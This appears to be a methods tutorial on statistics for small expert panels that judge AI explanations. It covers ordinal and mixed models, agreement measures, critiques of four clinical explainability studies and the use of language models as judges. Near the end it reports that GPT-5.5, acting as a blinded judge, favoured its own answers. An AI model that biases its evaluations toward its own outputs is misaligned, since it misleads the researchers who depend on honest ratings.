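$$\Pr(\text{rating} \le k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_k-\beta x-a_e-b_d)}}.$$

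Here $x$ is 1 for method A and 0 for method B, $a_e$ is the expert's leniency, and $b_d$ is the document's effect. If $\beta$ is 0.7, the odds of a rating above any given cut-off are twice as high for method A as for method B. If experts may prefer different methods, the model needs a separate $\beta$ for each expert.

In *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, Howcroft and Rieser (2021) found in simulations that ordinal models with effects for raters and items detected small differences better than analyses that assumed equal steps between ratings. In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke warn that researchers who treat ratings as ordinary numbers cannot be sure of noticing when this goes wrong. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) wrote a tutorial on fitting ordinal models in R.

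Syiem and Velloso report broad agreement that a single question needs an ordinal method, though some statisticians still defend averages when each score combines several questions. With 24 ratings per method, some categories may be nearly empty. If so, the ordinal model will estimate their cut-offs poorly. Showing how often each expert used each rating takes little space and lets readers judge for themselves.

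### Choices between two explanations

For side-by-side choices, the win difference is the easiest result to read. Feng and colleagues tested it by randomly swapping winner and loser in half of the comparisons, leaving ties unchanged, and repeating this many times. They estimated the margin of error with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data with replacement. Resampling questions gave an interval of 18.4 to 30.8 points for OpenEvidence's accuracy lead, and resampling physicians gave 18.4 to 30.7. The physician check works with 100 physicians, but three experts allow only ten different samples.

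When a study compares more than two methods, a Bradley-Terry model can combine all the choices into one ranking. It gives each method a strength $\pi$, and A beats B with probability $\pi_A/(\pi_A+\pi_B)$. Davidson's version adds a term $\nu$ for ties:

$$\Pr(A \text{ wins})=\frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A+\pi_B+\nu\sqrt{\pi_A\pi_B}}.$$

If we fit the model only to the accuracy judgements between OpenEvidence and GPT-5.5, the ratio of strengths is the ratio of wins to losses, 45.0/14.7 or about 3.1, and $\nu$ is about 1.6. With only two methods, the model adds no information beyond the win, loss and tie counts. With four, it can estimate how two methods compare even if experts rarely saw that pair, because experts also compared both with the other methods.

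The model assumes that each method has a single strength, but experts could prefer A to B for its brevity, B to C for its detail and C to A for its clarity. Feng and colleagues called their Davidson analysis exploratory because of such assumptions. The standard model also treats every choice as independent, so its intervals are too narrow with a small panel.

### Why mixed models struggle with few experts

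Jesus and colleagues compared accuracy with chi-squared tests and ratings with rank tests. Both kinds of test assume that the judgements are independent, but three analysts made all of them. A mixed model avoids this problem by including separate terms for the experts and documents. It treats the experts as a random sample and estimates how much experts in general differ.

Two to five experts provide very little information for this estimate, and it is quite often exactly zero. The software then reports a "singular fit", and the model treats all experts as having the same preference. In the previous section's example, the experts do differ in their preferences, but with 24 documents the estimate would still be zero about 35% of the time with two experts, 18% with three and 6% with five.

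A common rule is to use a mixed model only with at least five groups (here, experts). Gomes (2022) questions this rule in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*. He simulated tree heights at three, five or ten sites and found that having few sites did little harm to estimates of how sunlight affects height. However, sunlight had the same effect at every site. In a study of explanations, that would mean experts differ in leniency but all prefer one method over another by the same amount.

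*Fixed or random?* (Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler, 2022) also simulates the harder case, in which the effect itself varies, using the effect of temperature on plant height on two to eight mountains. The mixed model found a non-existent average effect in about 10% of simulations when the fit was singular and in only 1–3% when it was not, compared with the expected 5%. A model that ignored the mountains was wrong in 20% of simulations, and in 80% when the mountains differed more.

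Oberpriller and colleagues recommend starting with a mixed model however few groups there are, and switching to fixed effects if the fit is singular. Switching prevents the most overconfident results. But in a study of explanations, the usual fixed-effects analysis estimates the average preference of the experts who took part, so a researcher who switches also has to limit the claim to those experts.

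### Comparing the remedies on one data set

The main alternatives to a plain mixed model are:

- Treating the experts as fixed. This limits the claim to the panel.
- Correcting for the small sample. The Satterthwaite and Kenward-Roger methods replace the usual threshold of about two standard errors with a higher one that depends on how little data the estimate rests on.
- A randomisation test. It needs no estimate of how much experts differ, but its p-value also covers only the experts in the study.
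- A Bayesian model. The researcher states in advance how much experts are likely to differ, and the model combines this prior with the data.

The table shows the results of applying three of these, along with an uncorrected mixed model, to the invented ratings in which the experts preferred A by 0.90, 0.55 and 0.05 points. The calculations treat the rating steps as equal to keep the arithmetic simple. The Bayesian rows assume that the other variances are known and favour neither method in advance. The prior for the standard deviation of experts' true preferences is the right half of a bell curve centred on zero. The narrower version gives a 95% probability that this standard deviation is below one point, and the wider version gives the same probability that it is below two.

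| Analysis | Claim covers | Average preference for A, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Experts fixed | These experts | 0.12 to 0.88 |
| Mixed model, no correction | Experts in general | −0.05 to 1.05 |
| Mixed model, Satterthwaite correction | Experts in general | −0.36 to 1.36 |
| Bayesian, narrower prior | Experts in general | −0.16 to 1.16 |
| Bayesian, wider prior | Experts in general | −0.41 to 1.41 |

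The estimate is 0.50 points in every row, but a researcher could report a clear preference or an uncertain one depending on the row. For a hospital whose only coders are these three, the first row is the right one, and it favours A. The second row is the one to avoid, because it uses a threshold suited to large samples to draw a conclusion about experts in general.

The corrected model and the Bayesian model are both defensible for a general claim. With a small panel, the Bayesian model has two advantages. It can't estimate the variation between experts as exactly zero, and it can use earlier findings on how much experts differ. With the narrower prior, it gives a 94% probability that experts in general prefer A on average, which is easier to act on than a non-significant p-value.

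In a Bayesian analysis, three experts provide so little data on how much experts vary that the prior partly determines the result. Widening the prior made the interval almost 40% wider. The researcher should therefore fix the prior before revealing the key, explain where it comes from and also report the result with a wider prior.

### How agreement measures work

Two experts who say yes to most highlights will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the share of items on which they agree and $p_e$ the share expected by chance, given how often each says yes, then

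$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance. Weighted kappa, which is used for ratings, treats ratings of 1 and 5 as a larger disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger panels by averaging agreement over all pairs of raters and calculating chance agreement from their pooled answers. It treats ratings as unordered categories and can't use items that some experts skipped. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle ordered ratings and missing answers.

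Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, compared Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha in simulations. With complete data, the two gave nearly identical results. When half the answers were missing at random, alpha stayed accurate, while kappa was off by more than 20%. They also had four pathologists assess 50 breast cancer biopsies. On a ten-level measure of how fast the tumour cells were dividing, agreement was 0.20 when the analysis ignored the order of the levels and 0.81 when it used the order, because the pathologists rarely chose exactly the same level but usually chose a nearby one.

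Percentage agreement should also be reported with a definition of what counts as agreement. Feng and colleagues reported about 75% agreement between physicians, but they counted any two ratings within one point of each other on a five-point scale as agreeing. Two people rating at random would agree 52% of the time by that standard. Weighted kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the qualities and 0.09 for verifiability. The team describes most of these values as moderate to high, but by a common guideline, agreement is substantial only above 0.6.

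### Rare answers and small shared sets

Kappa can look disappointing when one answer is rare. Suppose two experts each mark 10 of 100 fragments as informative. They agree on 8 of these and on 88 uninformative ones, so raw agreement is 96%, the figure in Stremmel and colleagues' study of medical fragments. Chance agreement is $0.1^2+0.9^2$, or 82%, so

$$\kappa=\frac{0.96-0.82}{1-0.82}=0.78.$$

If each expert had marked half the fragments as informative, the same 96% agreement would give a kappa of 0.92. The lower kappa here is justified, because agreeing on many obviously uninformative fragments is easy. But it means readers can't compare kappas from studies with different shares of positive items. It helps to report agreement on the positive items separately. Here, each expert confirmed 8 of the 10 fragments the other had marked as informative.

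The three fraud analysts in Jesus and colleagues' study are a more extreme case. When they saw the model's score as well as the purchase data, Fleiss' kappa fell from 0.41 to −0.02, while raw agreement fell much less, from 77% to 63%. In the score arm, they judged 77% of the shared purchases legitimate, so chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, slightly more than they achieved.

The analysts shared few purchases and judged few of them fraudulent, so a handful of disagreements had a large effect on kappa. An eighth of the 200 purchases would be 25 shared purchases, but the exact percentages that Jesus and colleagues report are only possible with 20 or 40, not 25. If there were 20, all three analysts agreed on 13 purchases with the data alone and on 9 with the score, so a difference of four purchases would account for the sharp drop in kappa.

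An invented set of 25 purchases shows how uncertain such a kappa is. All three analysts approve 13 purchases and decline 3. They split on the other 9, with one analyst declining in 6 cases and two in 3. Pairs of analysts agree 76% of the time and Fleiss' kappa is 0.40, close to the real values with the data alone. The 95% interval for kappa runs from about 0.1 to 0.7, so agreement could be barely better than chance or quite good. With sets of this size, the 95% interval for the fall in kappa from 0.41 to −0.02 runs from about zero to 0.8.

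The interval also depends on how it is calculated. A standard formula for Fleiss' kappa gives a narrower interval for the same 25 purchases, 0.18 to 0.63, because the formula is correct only if true agreement is at chance level. Zapf and colleagues found that it usually produces intervals that are too narrow, and recommend a bootstrap that redraws whole items together with all their ratings. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* repeats this advice. In Zapf and colleagues' data, four pathologists agreed unanimously on 96% of the biopsies for one measurement, with a kappa of 0.88. The standard formula gave an interval of 0.76 to 0.99, and the bootstrap gave 0.65 to 1.00. If experts judge several highlights per document, the bootstrap should redraw documents instead of highlights.

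When the analysts saw explanations as well as the score, kappa was 0.53 for LIME, 0.30 for TreeInterpreter and 0.15 for SHAP. Jesus and colleagues conclude that LIME improved agreement, but the sets were again small. High agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the analysts agreed with each other most when using LIME but made fewer correct decisions with it than with the data alone.

### What disagreement can mean

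A comparison between methods can still be valid when agreement is low, because two experts can disagree about many individual highlights and both prefer method A overall. Low agreement does need an explanation, and the usual causes have different remedies.

Unclear instructions are the easiest cause of disagreement to fix. If one coder counts a drug name as evidence of a diagnosis and another requires the diagnosis itself, they may have understood "supports" differently. Signs of this include disagreements that cluster around one word in the question and experts who answer repeated items inconsistently. The pilot is the time to find the problem and rewrite the question, because changing the instructions during the main study would make early and late answers incomparable.

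Experts can also agree on which highlights are better but differ in strictness. Suppose one expert accepts 30 of 100 highlights and another accepts 10, all of them among the first expert's 30. They agree on 80% of the highlights and kappa is only 0.41, although they never contradict each other about which of two highlights is better. Comparing how often each expert accepts a highlight reveals the difference in strictness, which does little harm to the comparison of methods if every expert judges every method.

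The remaining disagreements may reflect differences in professional judgement. If each expert answers repeated items consistently and can give a reason, their disagreement is a finding of the study. For example, a cardiologist and a hospital coder may have good grounds for disagreeing about whether a laboratory value is enough evidence for heart failure. An explanation method that satisfies only one of them will lead to disputes when they use it at work.

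Adjudication, in which the experts or an additional colleague settle on one answer, makes sense when a question has a correct answer and the study needs it, for example whether a record mentions a diagnosis or which code the official rules require. The adjudicator should not know which method produced the highlight, and the original answers should stay in the data. For matters of judgement, such as whether an explanation is convincing, reporting the split is better because a majority vote among three experts makes a 2–1 result look as certain as 3–0.

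### What to publish

The most useful thing to publish is a file with one row per judgement, giving the expert's code, the document, the method, the position on screen, the sitting, the time taken and the answer. Anyone can then recalculate each expert's result, try another statistical model or pool several small studies. The researcher should also publish the instructions, the allocation schedule with its random seed, and the analysis script.

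Feng and colleagues published their questions, answers, ratings and code, so readers can investigate odd results. When they resampled physicians instead of questions, Claude's accuracy score changed from −1.5 to −7.5 and became significant. Resampling differently should affect the interval but barely move the estimate. The most likely reason for the shift is that only one analysis corrected for the extra comparisons with OpenEvidence. Readers should be able to settle this by checking the published code.

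Patient records usually have to stay private, but researchers may be able to publish their length, type and diagnosis codes. The experts need protection too. If a study names its hospital and describes one of three coders as a cardiac specialist, colleagues will be able to identify that coder's mistakes. The researcher should agree with the experts beforehand on what to release.

Shimorina and Belz's datasheet covers any single experiment in which people assess directly comparable systems. It includes questions about how the researchers chose the outputs, who the evaluators were, what training they had, what they saw on screen and how much control they had over their pace. Researchers studying explanations can answer nearly all of these questions directly, and for some of them, screenshots of every arm are better than a description.

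Medical researchers use CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomised trials. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, list 30 items, and *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* gives reasons and examples for each. The checklist focuses on trials that assign each participant to one of two groups, so not every item suits a study in which all experts see all methods. The following do:

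- where readers can find the protocol and the statistical analysis plan (item 3), and the data and code (item 4);
- who funded the study and what part they played, and the authors' conflicts of interest (item 5), which here include having built one of the methods;
- important changes after the study started, including analyses nobody had planned, with reasons (item 10);
- who is included in each analysis and how the researchers handled missing data (item 21);
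- how many participants each result is based on (item 26), to which a study of explanations should add the number of documents and judgements.

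## Four published small studies examined

Readers can often work out from a paper's totals how far to trust its conclusions, even without the individual judgements. In each of the four studies below, clinicians judged explanations for models that read medical text. The studies had 1, 2, 3 and 28 clinicians, and all four leave out details that affect how strong the evidence is.

### One physician and four snippets per code

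*Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2018) presents a model that assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital discharge summaries. To test whether the text with the largest attention weights explained the codes, the team randomly sampled 100 predicted codes and compared four methods of finding evidence for them. Each method picked one four-word phrase per code, and the team added five words of context on either side.

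The first method picked phrases using the new model's attention weights. The second used a simpler neural network instead, and the third used a logistic regression, which gives each word a fixed weight for each code. The fourth used no model and picked the phrase most similar to the code's official description.

A physician saw the four snippets for a code together, without the names of the methods, and selected every snippet that adequately explained the code. He could also mark a snippet as highly informative.

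| Method | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 46 | 22 |
| Matching with the code's description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Simpler neural network | 36 | 13 |

All the snippets had the same format, so the physician could not identify the method from their length. He could still have recognised some of the matching snippets, since they repeat words from the description in front of him. Mullenbach and colleagues don't report whether they shuffled the order of the four snippets.

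They also report no significance test for these ratings. The largest gap is between attention weights and the simpler neural network, 46 against 36. The physician judged both methods on the same codes, so McNemar's test applies. If only attention succeeded on $b$ codes and only the simpler network on $c$, then $b-c$ must be 10, and the asymptotic version of the test gives

$$z=\frac{10}{\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

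The paper gives neither $b$ nor $c$, and the totals allow very different values.

| Both succeeded | Only attention | Only simpler network | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 codes | 10 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 28 codes | 18 | 8 | 0.05 |
| 17 codes | 29 | 19 | 0.15 |
| 0 codes | 46 | 36 | 0.27 |

The mid-p version gives almost the same range. The third row shows roughly what would happen if the two methods succeeded independently of each other. The real overlap is probably larger, because some records state a diagnosis plainly and different methods can pick the same text. In one example from Mullenbach and colleagues, attention and logistic regression chose the same snippet. The true p-value is therefore probably below 0.15, but readers can't tell whether it is below 0.05.

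The study provides no evidence that attention weights find better text than simple matching does. The differences between the two methods, 46 against 48 and 22 against 20, would not be significant however much their results overlapped. Because matching did this well without access to the model, the physician's approval of a snippet is evidence only of its plausibility.

The team dropped the cases, about 12%, in which no phrase in the record resembled the code's description, and they call this an "unfair" advantage for the matching method. Counting those cases as failures would have lowered matching's success rate from 48% to about 42%. Attention would then have come out ahead if it had found informative text for more than about one in seven of the dropped cases.

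It is also unclear whether the 46 informative snippets include the 22 highly informative ones, though the instructions suggest they do. If the two columns are separate, attention and matching tie at 68 and the simpler network has 49. The gap of 19 between attention and the simpler network would then be significant whatever the overlap (p ≤ 0.04). Publishing the physician's answers would settle both questions.

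According to the abstract, attention "identifies meaningful explanations for each code assignment". On the more likely reading of the results, the physician accepted fewer than half of the attention snippets. Some of the rejected snippets may be for codes that the model predicted incorrectly, and the record may contain no good evidence for those codes. On average, 5.5 of the model's eight most confident predictions per record were correct. The dataset includes the codes that human coders assigned, so the team could have reported results separately for correct and incorrect predictions without asking the physician anything more.

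### Two clinicians and two sets of records

In the blind test by Stremmel and colleagues described earlier, the first clinician marked 72 of the new method's 400 fragments as informative, 41 of the older method's and 7 of the random ones. All the fragments were the same length, so the blinding was probably good, but the team doesn't report the order in which the clinicians saw them.

The weakness is that the study ran the new method on the first 20 discharge summaries in the sample and the older method on the other 20. If the summaries were in random order, neither set should be systematically easier, but with only 20 in each, one could well be easier by chance.

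The team compared the methods with t-tests that treat every fragment as independent. For the first clinician, the new method's share of informative fragments was 18.0% and the older method's was 10.25%, so a test of this kind gives

$$z=\frac{0.180-0.1025}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.180\times0.820}{400}+\dfrac{0.1025\times0.8975}{400}}}\approx3.2,$$

and a p-value of about 0.002. But each record supplied about 20 fragments per method, so the design effect is $1+19\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation within a record, and $z$ shrinks by the square root of that.

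| Correlation within a record | Design effect | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 0.002 |
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.02 |
| 0.085 | 2.6 | 1.96 | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 4.8 | 1.4 | 0.15 |

A correlation of about 0.085 is therefore enough to remove significance at the 5% level. For the second clinician, who marked 75 and 45 fragments as informative, about 0.07 is enough. Correlations of this size would arise if a record's share of informative fragments typically differed from the average by about ten percentage points.

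Differences that large are plausible. In an earlier trial with a single reviewer, the same method with the same masking probability found informative text in 35 of 117 fragments, or 30%. The drop from 30% to 18% is larger than the gap between the two methods in the main study. The trial used ten times as many masking runs, which may have made the method more accurate. But the share of random fragments that reviewers found informative also fell, from 5% to about 2%, and the number of masking runs can't affect random fragments. This suggests that the records or the reviewers differed too, though there were few random fragments.

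The two clinicians gave the same answer for 96% of fragments, which is good evidence that individual judgements were reliable. But they judged the same fragments from the same records, so their agreement doesn't rule out that the new method happened to get easier records, which would make both clinicians' results favour it.

The gap between the new method and random text is much less sensitive to correlation within records. For the first clinician, 72 against 7 gives a $z$ of 8.0, which would remain significant unless that correlation exceeded 0.8. The older method's lead over random text, 41 against 7, would stop being significant at a correlation of about 0.3, which is high but not impossible. The study is therefore convincing evidence that the new method finds relevant text more often than chance, but only suggestive evidence that it beats the older one. The estimate that it finds 1.7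 times as many informative fragments as the older method is much less certain than the published p-values imply.

The team could have run both methods on all 40 summaries and shown the clinicians ten fragments per method from each summary, without changing the total number of fragments they judged. By the team's timings, the extra runs would have taken about 370 hours of computing, nearly all of it for the older method.

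The team could use the existing data to calculate the share of informative fragments in each record, then compare one set of 20 records with the other. This would be a small change because the study's code repository, Optum's *Long Medical Document LMs* (2022), includes the notebooks that generated the blind experiment and analysed its results.

### Three specialists and ten patients

In *TT-XAI*, Miok, Škrlj and colleagues (2025) examined whether giving a language model extracted keywords improved its explanations. They used discharge summaries from 467 hospital stays of patients with kidney stones. They trained a classifier to predict which stays would be longer than the median, and separately asked a language model to write a few steps of clinical reasoning about a patient. In one version, the language model received only the full summary. In the other, it also received a list of keywords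 that software had extracted from the summary.

Three medical specialists rated both versions for ten patients, on a scale from 1 to 5 for clarity and clinical usefulness.

| | Full text only | With keywords | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist 1 | 2.73 | 3.11 | 0.38 |
| Specialist 2 | 1.55 | 3.00 | 1.45 |
| Specialist 3 | 3.45 | 3.33 | −0.12 |
| Average | 2.58 | 3.15 | 0.57 |

Specialist 2 accounts for most of this difference and Specialist 3 slightly preferred the version without keywords, so the improvement isn't consistent, although the team describes it as "moderate but consistent". Without Specialist 2, the average difference would be 0.13 points. A t-test on the three differences gives a p-value of 0.34 and a 95% interval from −1.4 to 2.6 points, so it's unclear from this study which version specialists in general would prefer.

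The study could have shown more about these three specialists by comparing the two versions patient by patient, since each specialist rated both versions for every patient. If a specialist had rated one version higher for all ten patients, a sign test would have given a p-value of 0.002. Miok and colleagues report only averages and no test, so readers can't tell whether Specialist 2 preferred the keywords for nearly every patient or strongly disliked a few of the other explanations.

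The averages also don't fit ten ratings per version. Ten whole-number ratings average to at most one decimal place, such as 2.7, but the table gives 2.73. All three averages for the full-text version fit 11 ratings (30/11, 17/11 and 38/11), and all three for the keyword version fit nine (28/9, 27/9 and 30/9). Eleven and nine add up to the expected 20 explanations, so the team may have counted one keyword explanation as a full-text one. If so, correcting the mistake would change the average difference from 0.57 points to between 0.2 and 1.0, depending on how the specialists rated that explanation. The keyword version would still have the higher overall average, but Specialist 3 might prefer it as well.

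To make the explanations easier to read, the team had a language model condense each one into at most three bullet points, and the specialists saw only these summaries. This gave both versions the same format, which helps with blinding. But the language model received the extracted keywords along with the explanation, apparently for both versions. If so, the full-text version also got the keywords when it was condensed, and the ratings understate how much the keywords helped. Condensing the explanations without the keywords would have avoided this.

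Miok and colleagues call the evaluation blinded and say that they anonymised the pairs. They don't report whether the keyword version always came second, or whether the specialists could tell that each version kept the same label throughout. They chose the ten patients at random, apparently from 20 whose long stays the classifier had predicted correctly. If so, the specialists saw no explanations for wrong predictions.

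The ratings also provide no information about the classifier, because a separate language model wrote the reasoning and the prompts the team published contain the patient's summary but not the classifier's prediction.

Some problems with explanations can be found without experts. In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (Miok, Klemen and colleagues, 2026), most of the same team used these summaries to test LIME on a similar classifier. They removed the ten words that LIME ranked highest, one at a time, from each of 20 summaries. The classifier's confidence usually dropped sharply after the first one or two removals and changed little after the first three or four. The words that LIME chose most often included "no", "and" and stray underscores. A team planning an expert study could use a check like this to decide how many highlighted words to show, so that specialists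 don't waste time judging ten when only three or four matter.

### Seven formats and 28 clinicians

CHiRPE (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a system that uses interview transcripts to predict whether someone is at high risk of psychosis. Its developers asked 28 psychiatrists, psychologists and trained research assistants to rate seven ways of presenting its SHAP explanations. The first two were standard displays, and the other five were new formats that the team had developed with clinicians. Five clinicians also answered questions on a seven-point scale, including how well each format matched the way they would understand symptoms.

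| Position and format | Interpretability, 1–5 (28 clinicians) | Fit with clinical reasoning, 1–7 (5 clinicians) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bar plot of words | 2.18 | 2.0 |
| 2. Transcript with coloured words | 2.50 | 2.4 |
| 3. Bar plot of symptoms | 3.71 | 4.2 |
| 4. Selected sentences | 4.25 | 5.4 |
| 5. One written narrative | 4.08 | 5.8 |
| 6. Symptom plot and narrative | 4.32 | 6.0 |
| 7. Several narratives | 4.21 | 6.0 |

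The team reports a result of $F(6,28)=26.5$ from a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which tests whether the formats' average ratings differ by more than chance. The first number in brackets is the number of formats minus one. The second, the error degrees of freedom, reflects how much data was used to estimate chance variation. If $n$ clinicians each rate $k$ formats, it should be $(k-1)(n-1)$. With seven formats, that is $6\times27=162$ for 28 clinicians and $6\times4=24$ for five.

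The figure of 28 could have arisen in at least two ways. The team may have written the number of clinicians by mistake, or they may have analysed five ratings per format as if 35 different people had given them, since $35-7=28$. The second error would be more serious, because it would ignore that the same clinicians rated every format and would leave out most of the ratings. Readers can't tell which happened. An $F$ of 26.5 would be highly significant with any of these numbers, so if that value is correct, the conclusion that the ratings differ doesn't depend on how the 28 arose.

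The follow-up tests support a narrower claim than the abstract makes. The four formats with written text (4 to 7) scored significantly higher than both standard displays. The appendix does not list the symptom plot, another new format, as doing so. The abstract says the clinicians especially preferred the combination of graph and text, but the team found no significant differences among the top four formats. The combination beat the selected sentences by an average of 0.07 points, or two rating points in total across 28 clinicians. In the written comments, 6 of 20 favoured combining graphs and text. This gives the combination some support, but the comments do not compare all the clinicians' preferences.

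Researchers cannot hide whether an explanation is a graph or a paragraph. The CHiRPE team could have hidden which formats they hoped would win and described the study neutrally, but they praised the system in the questionnaire. They told clinicians that CHiRPE was more than 90% accurate, called this "very exciting" because the clinicians might not need to rate the interviews themselves in future, and invited them to join the paper as clinical advisors. They also named the two standard displays as SHAP plots and highlighted text.

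The printed questionnaire lists the standard displays first, and Fong and colleagues don't report shuffling the formats. If every clinician saw them in this order, they could apply what they had learned from the standard displays when they rated the new formats. They had also seen the symptom plot and the narrative separately before they rated the two combined. The ratings rise almost steadily with position in the questionnaire, which could be because the new formats are better, because practice helps, or both. Practice alone is unlikely to explain the gap of about two points between the word plot and the written formats, but it could easily have changed the order of the top four.

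The questionnaire also appears to show only one example of each format, so the study has plenty of clinicians but perhaps only one patient. Small expert studies usually have the opposite problem. With the invented variances from the earlier planning example, 28 clinicians and one patient would give a standard error of 0.67 points when generalizing to other clinicians and patients. Showing each clinician a different patient in all seven formats would reduce the standard error to 0.25, and the questionnaire would still take about ten minutes.

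These clinicians found written summaries much easier to understand than plots of single words, but their ratings don't show whether the summaries are accurate. The system uses SHAP to choose which symptoms to describe, and a language model then writes the summary from the interview. An automatic check found contradictions in about 7% of the summaries' statements. Clinicians would have been unlikely to notice these while rating how clear an example was.

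A narrative about a symptom that barely affected the prediction would have made a good placebo. It could have replaced one of the two narrative-only formats without lengthening the questionnaire.

### The four designs compared

None of the four studies had clinicians use an explanation to make a decision, so all measured plausibility or clarity rather than utility. The last row of the table lists changes to the studies that would have taken no more of the clinicians' time.

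| | Mullenbach and colleagues | Stremmel and colleagues | Miok and colleagues | Fong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 1 | 2 | 3 | 28, with 5 in the follow-up |
| Material | 100 codes | 400 fragments per method | 10 patients | Apparently one example per format |
| Same documents for every method? | Yes | No, 20 records each | Yes | Not reported |
| Method hidden? | Yes | Yes | Yes, with few details | No |
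| Random order reported? | No | No | No | No |
| Comparison that tests the content | Matching with the code's description | Random fragments | None | None |
| Significance test | None | Treats fragments as independent | None | Degrees of freedom don't fit the design |
| Best-supported result | Attention did no better than matching | New method beats random text | Specialists disagreed about the keywords | Written formats are clearer than word plots |
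| Changes at no extra expert time | Report the overlaps, count failed matches, separate right and wrong codes | Run both methods on all 40 records, analyse by record | Condense without keywords, check the counts, publish each rating | Shuffle the formats, use a neutral introduction, vary the patient |

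## Using language models to extend a small expert panel

A language model can rate thousands of explanations at little cost in the days it takes three experts to rate 50. A model that rates or compares explanations in place of a person is called a model judge. For *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners. Those in industry said automated judges were almost always their default for evaluating open-ended text. One professor still collects human ratings for a small subset and compares them with the automated scores.

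A researcher with a small panel could use a language model as a judge to replace the experts, to screen a long list of explanation methods before the experts see any, or to supplement the experts' ratings with many cheap ones. All three uses depend on how well the model's ratings match those of experts.

### How closely model judges match people

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced many researchers to using language models as judges. According to *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026), it found that GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators more than 80% of the time, about as often as two humans agreed. But those evaluators judged answers to general questions, which need less specialist knowledge than medical records do.

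Feng and colleagues compared language models' judgments with those of specialist physicians. They gave the three general-purpose models in their study the same blinded pairs of answers as the physicians and asked the same five questions about each pair. Each model therefore judged some of its own answers. The models generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was the best system, but they ranked the other systems differently.

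The team used Kendall's tau (−1 for opposite rankings) to measure how closely the judge's rankings matched the physicians', and averaged it over the five qualities. Four systems form six pairs, or 30 across the five qualities, and each average corresponds to the number of these pairs that the judge and the physicians put in the same order.

| Judge | Average tau | Pairs in the same order as physicians |
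|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 22 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27 | 19 of 30 |
| All three models combined | −0.07 | 14 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.20 | 12 of 30 |

Random guessing would match 15 pairs on average. A judge that ranked OpenEvidence first on every quality would match at least 15, even if it reversed the order of the other three systems. GPT-5.5 and the combined panel each matched fewer than 15, so each ranked another system above OpenEvidence on at least one quality.

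Despite the blinding, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical utility. Combining the judges didn't correct this bias, and the combined panel agreed with the physicians less than Claude or Gemini did alone.

These correlations are imprecise because there were only four systems. The physicians barely separated Claude from Gemini on accuracy, yet swapping the two would lower a judge's tau for accuracy by 0.33. The model judges also reported larger differences between systems than the physicians did. This may be partly because the judges were instructed to call a tie only when the answers were truly indistinguishable. If the physicians had no such instruction, they would have called more ties, which makes differences smaller.

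*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study of how well language models forecast events, reports a much closer match. Blinded human raters and a model judge scored the reasoning behind 170 forecasts on a five-point scale. Their scores differed by 0.42 points on average, and over 94% were within one point. But close scores don't necessarily show that the judge can tell good reasoning from bad. The paper gives variances of 0.27 to 0.36, apparently for the human ratings. If so, a judge that gave every forecast the same typical score would have matched the human raters about as closely.

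### A model judge for explanation methods

*XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, GPT-5.4, to judge explanations themselves. The explained models made predictions from tables of data, such as whether a customer would leave a phone company. The explanations came from five methods, including SHAP, LIME and DiCE, which lists changes to the input that would change a prediction. GPT-5.4 played the part of a developer, data scientist, manager or end user and rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, producing 17,252 sets of ratings.

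For the human check, 48 people recruited online rated explanations of one customer's case. Four of these explanations were text only, and each was rated on eight qualities, which gave 32 average ratings to compare with GPT-5.4's. The correlation was 0.69, but it reflects differences between qualities as well as differences between explanations. If people and the model both rate clarity high and transparency low, the correlation rises even if they disagree about which explanation is better.

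Agreement between the participants and GPT-5.4 varied widely by quality. On actionability, meaning how much an explanation helps the user take the right next step, they ranked the four explanations in almost opposite orders (a correlation of −0.89). On simplicity and transparency, their rankings were identical. With only four explanations, a random ranking would match perfectly one time in 24, so neither the high nor the low correlations are reliable. The participants were also not domain experts.

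GPT-5.4's ratings of faithfulness are its least convincing. A judge that sees only an explanation has no more access to the model's computations than a human expert does. The explanation method accounted for about 87% of the variation in these ratings, and SHAP scored 2.2 points higher than LIME on average. The judge was not blinded, because its instructions named the explanation method and the type of model, so it may have rated SHAP's reputation as much as the explanation itself. The team also removed the features that SHAP and LIME ranked highest and measured how much the model's output changed. These changes had almost no correlation with the faithfulness ratings (−0.13).

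The ratings also depended on which model was the judge. When the text-only ratings were repeated with Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Small 4, the correlation for overall interpretability was 0.67 between GPT-5.4 and Claude but about zero between Claude and Mistral. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues, who ran the comparison, describe the patterns as broadly similar. They recommend using model judges for large-scale screening alongside human studies, not to replace them.

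### Letting experts write the criteria

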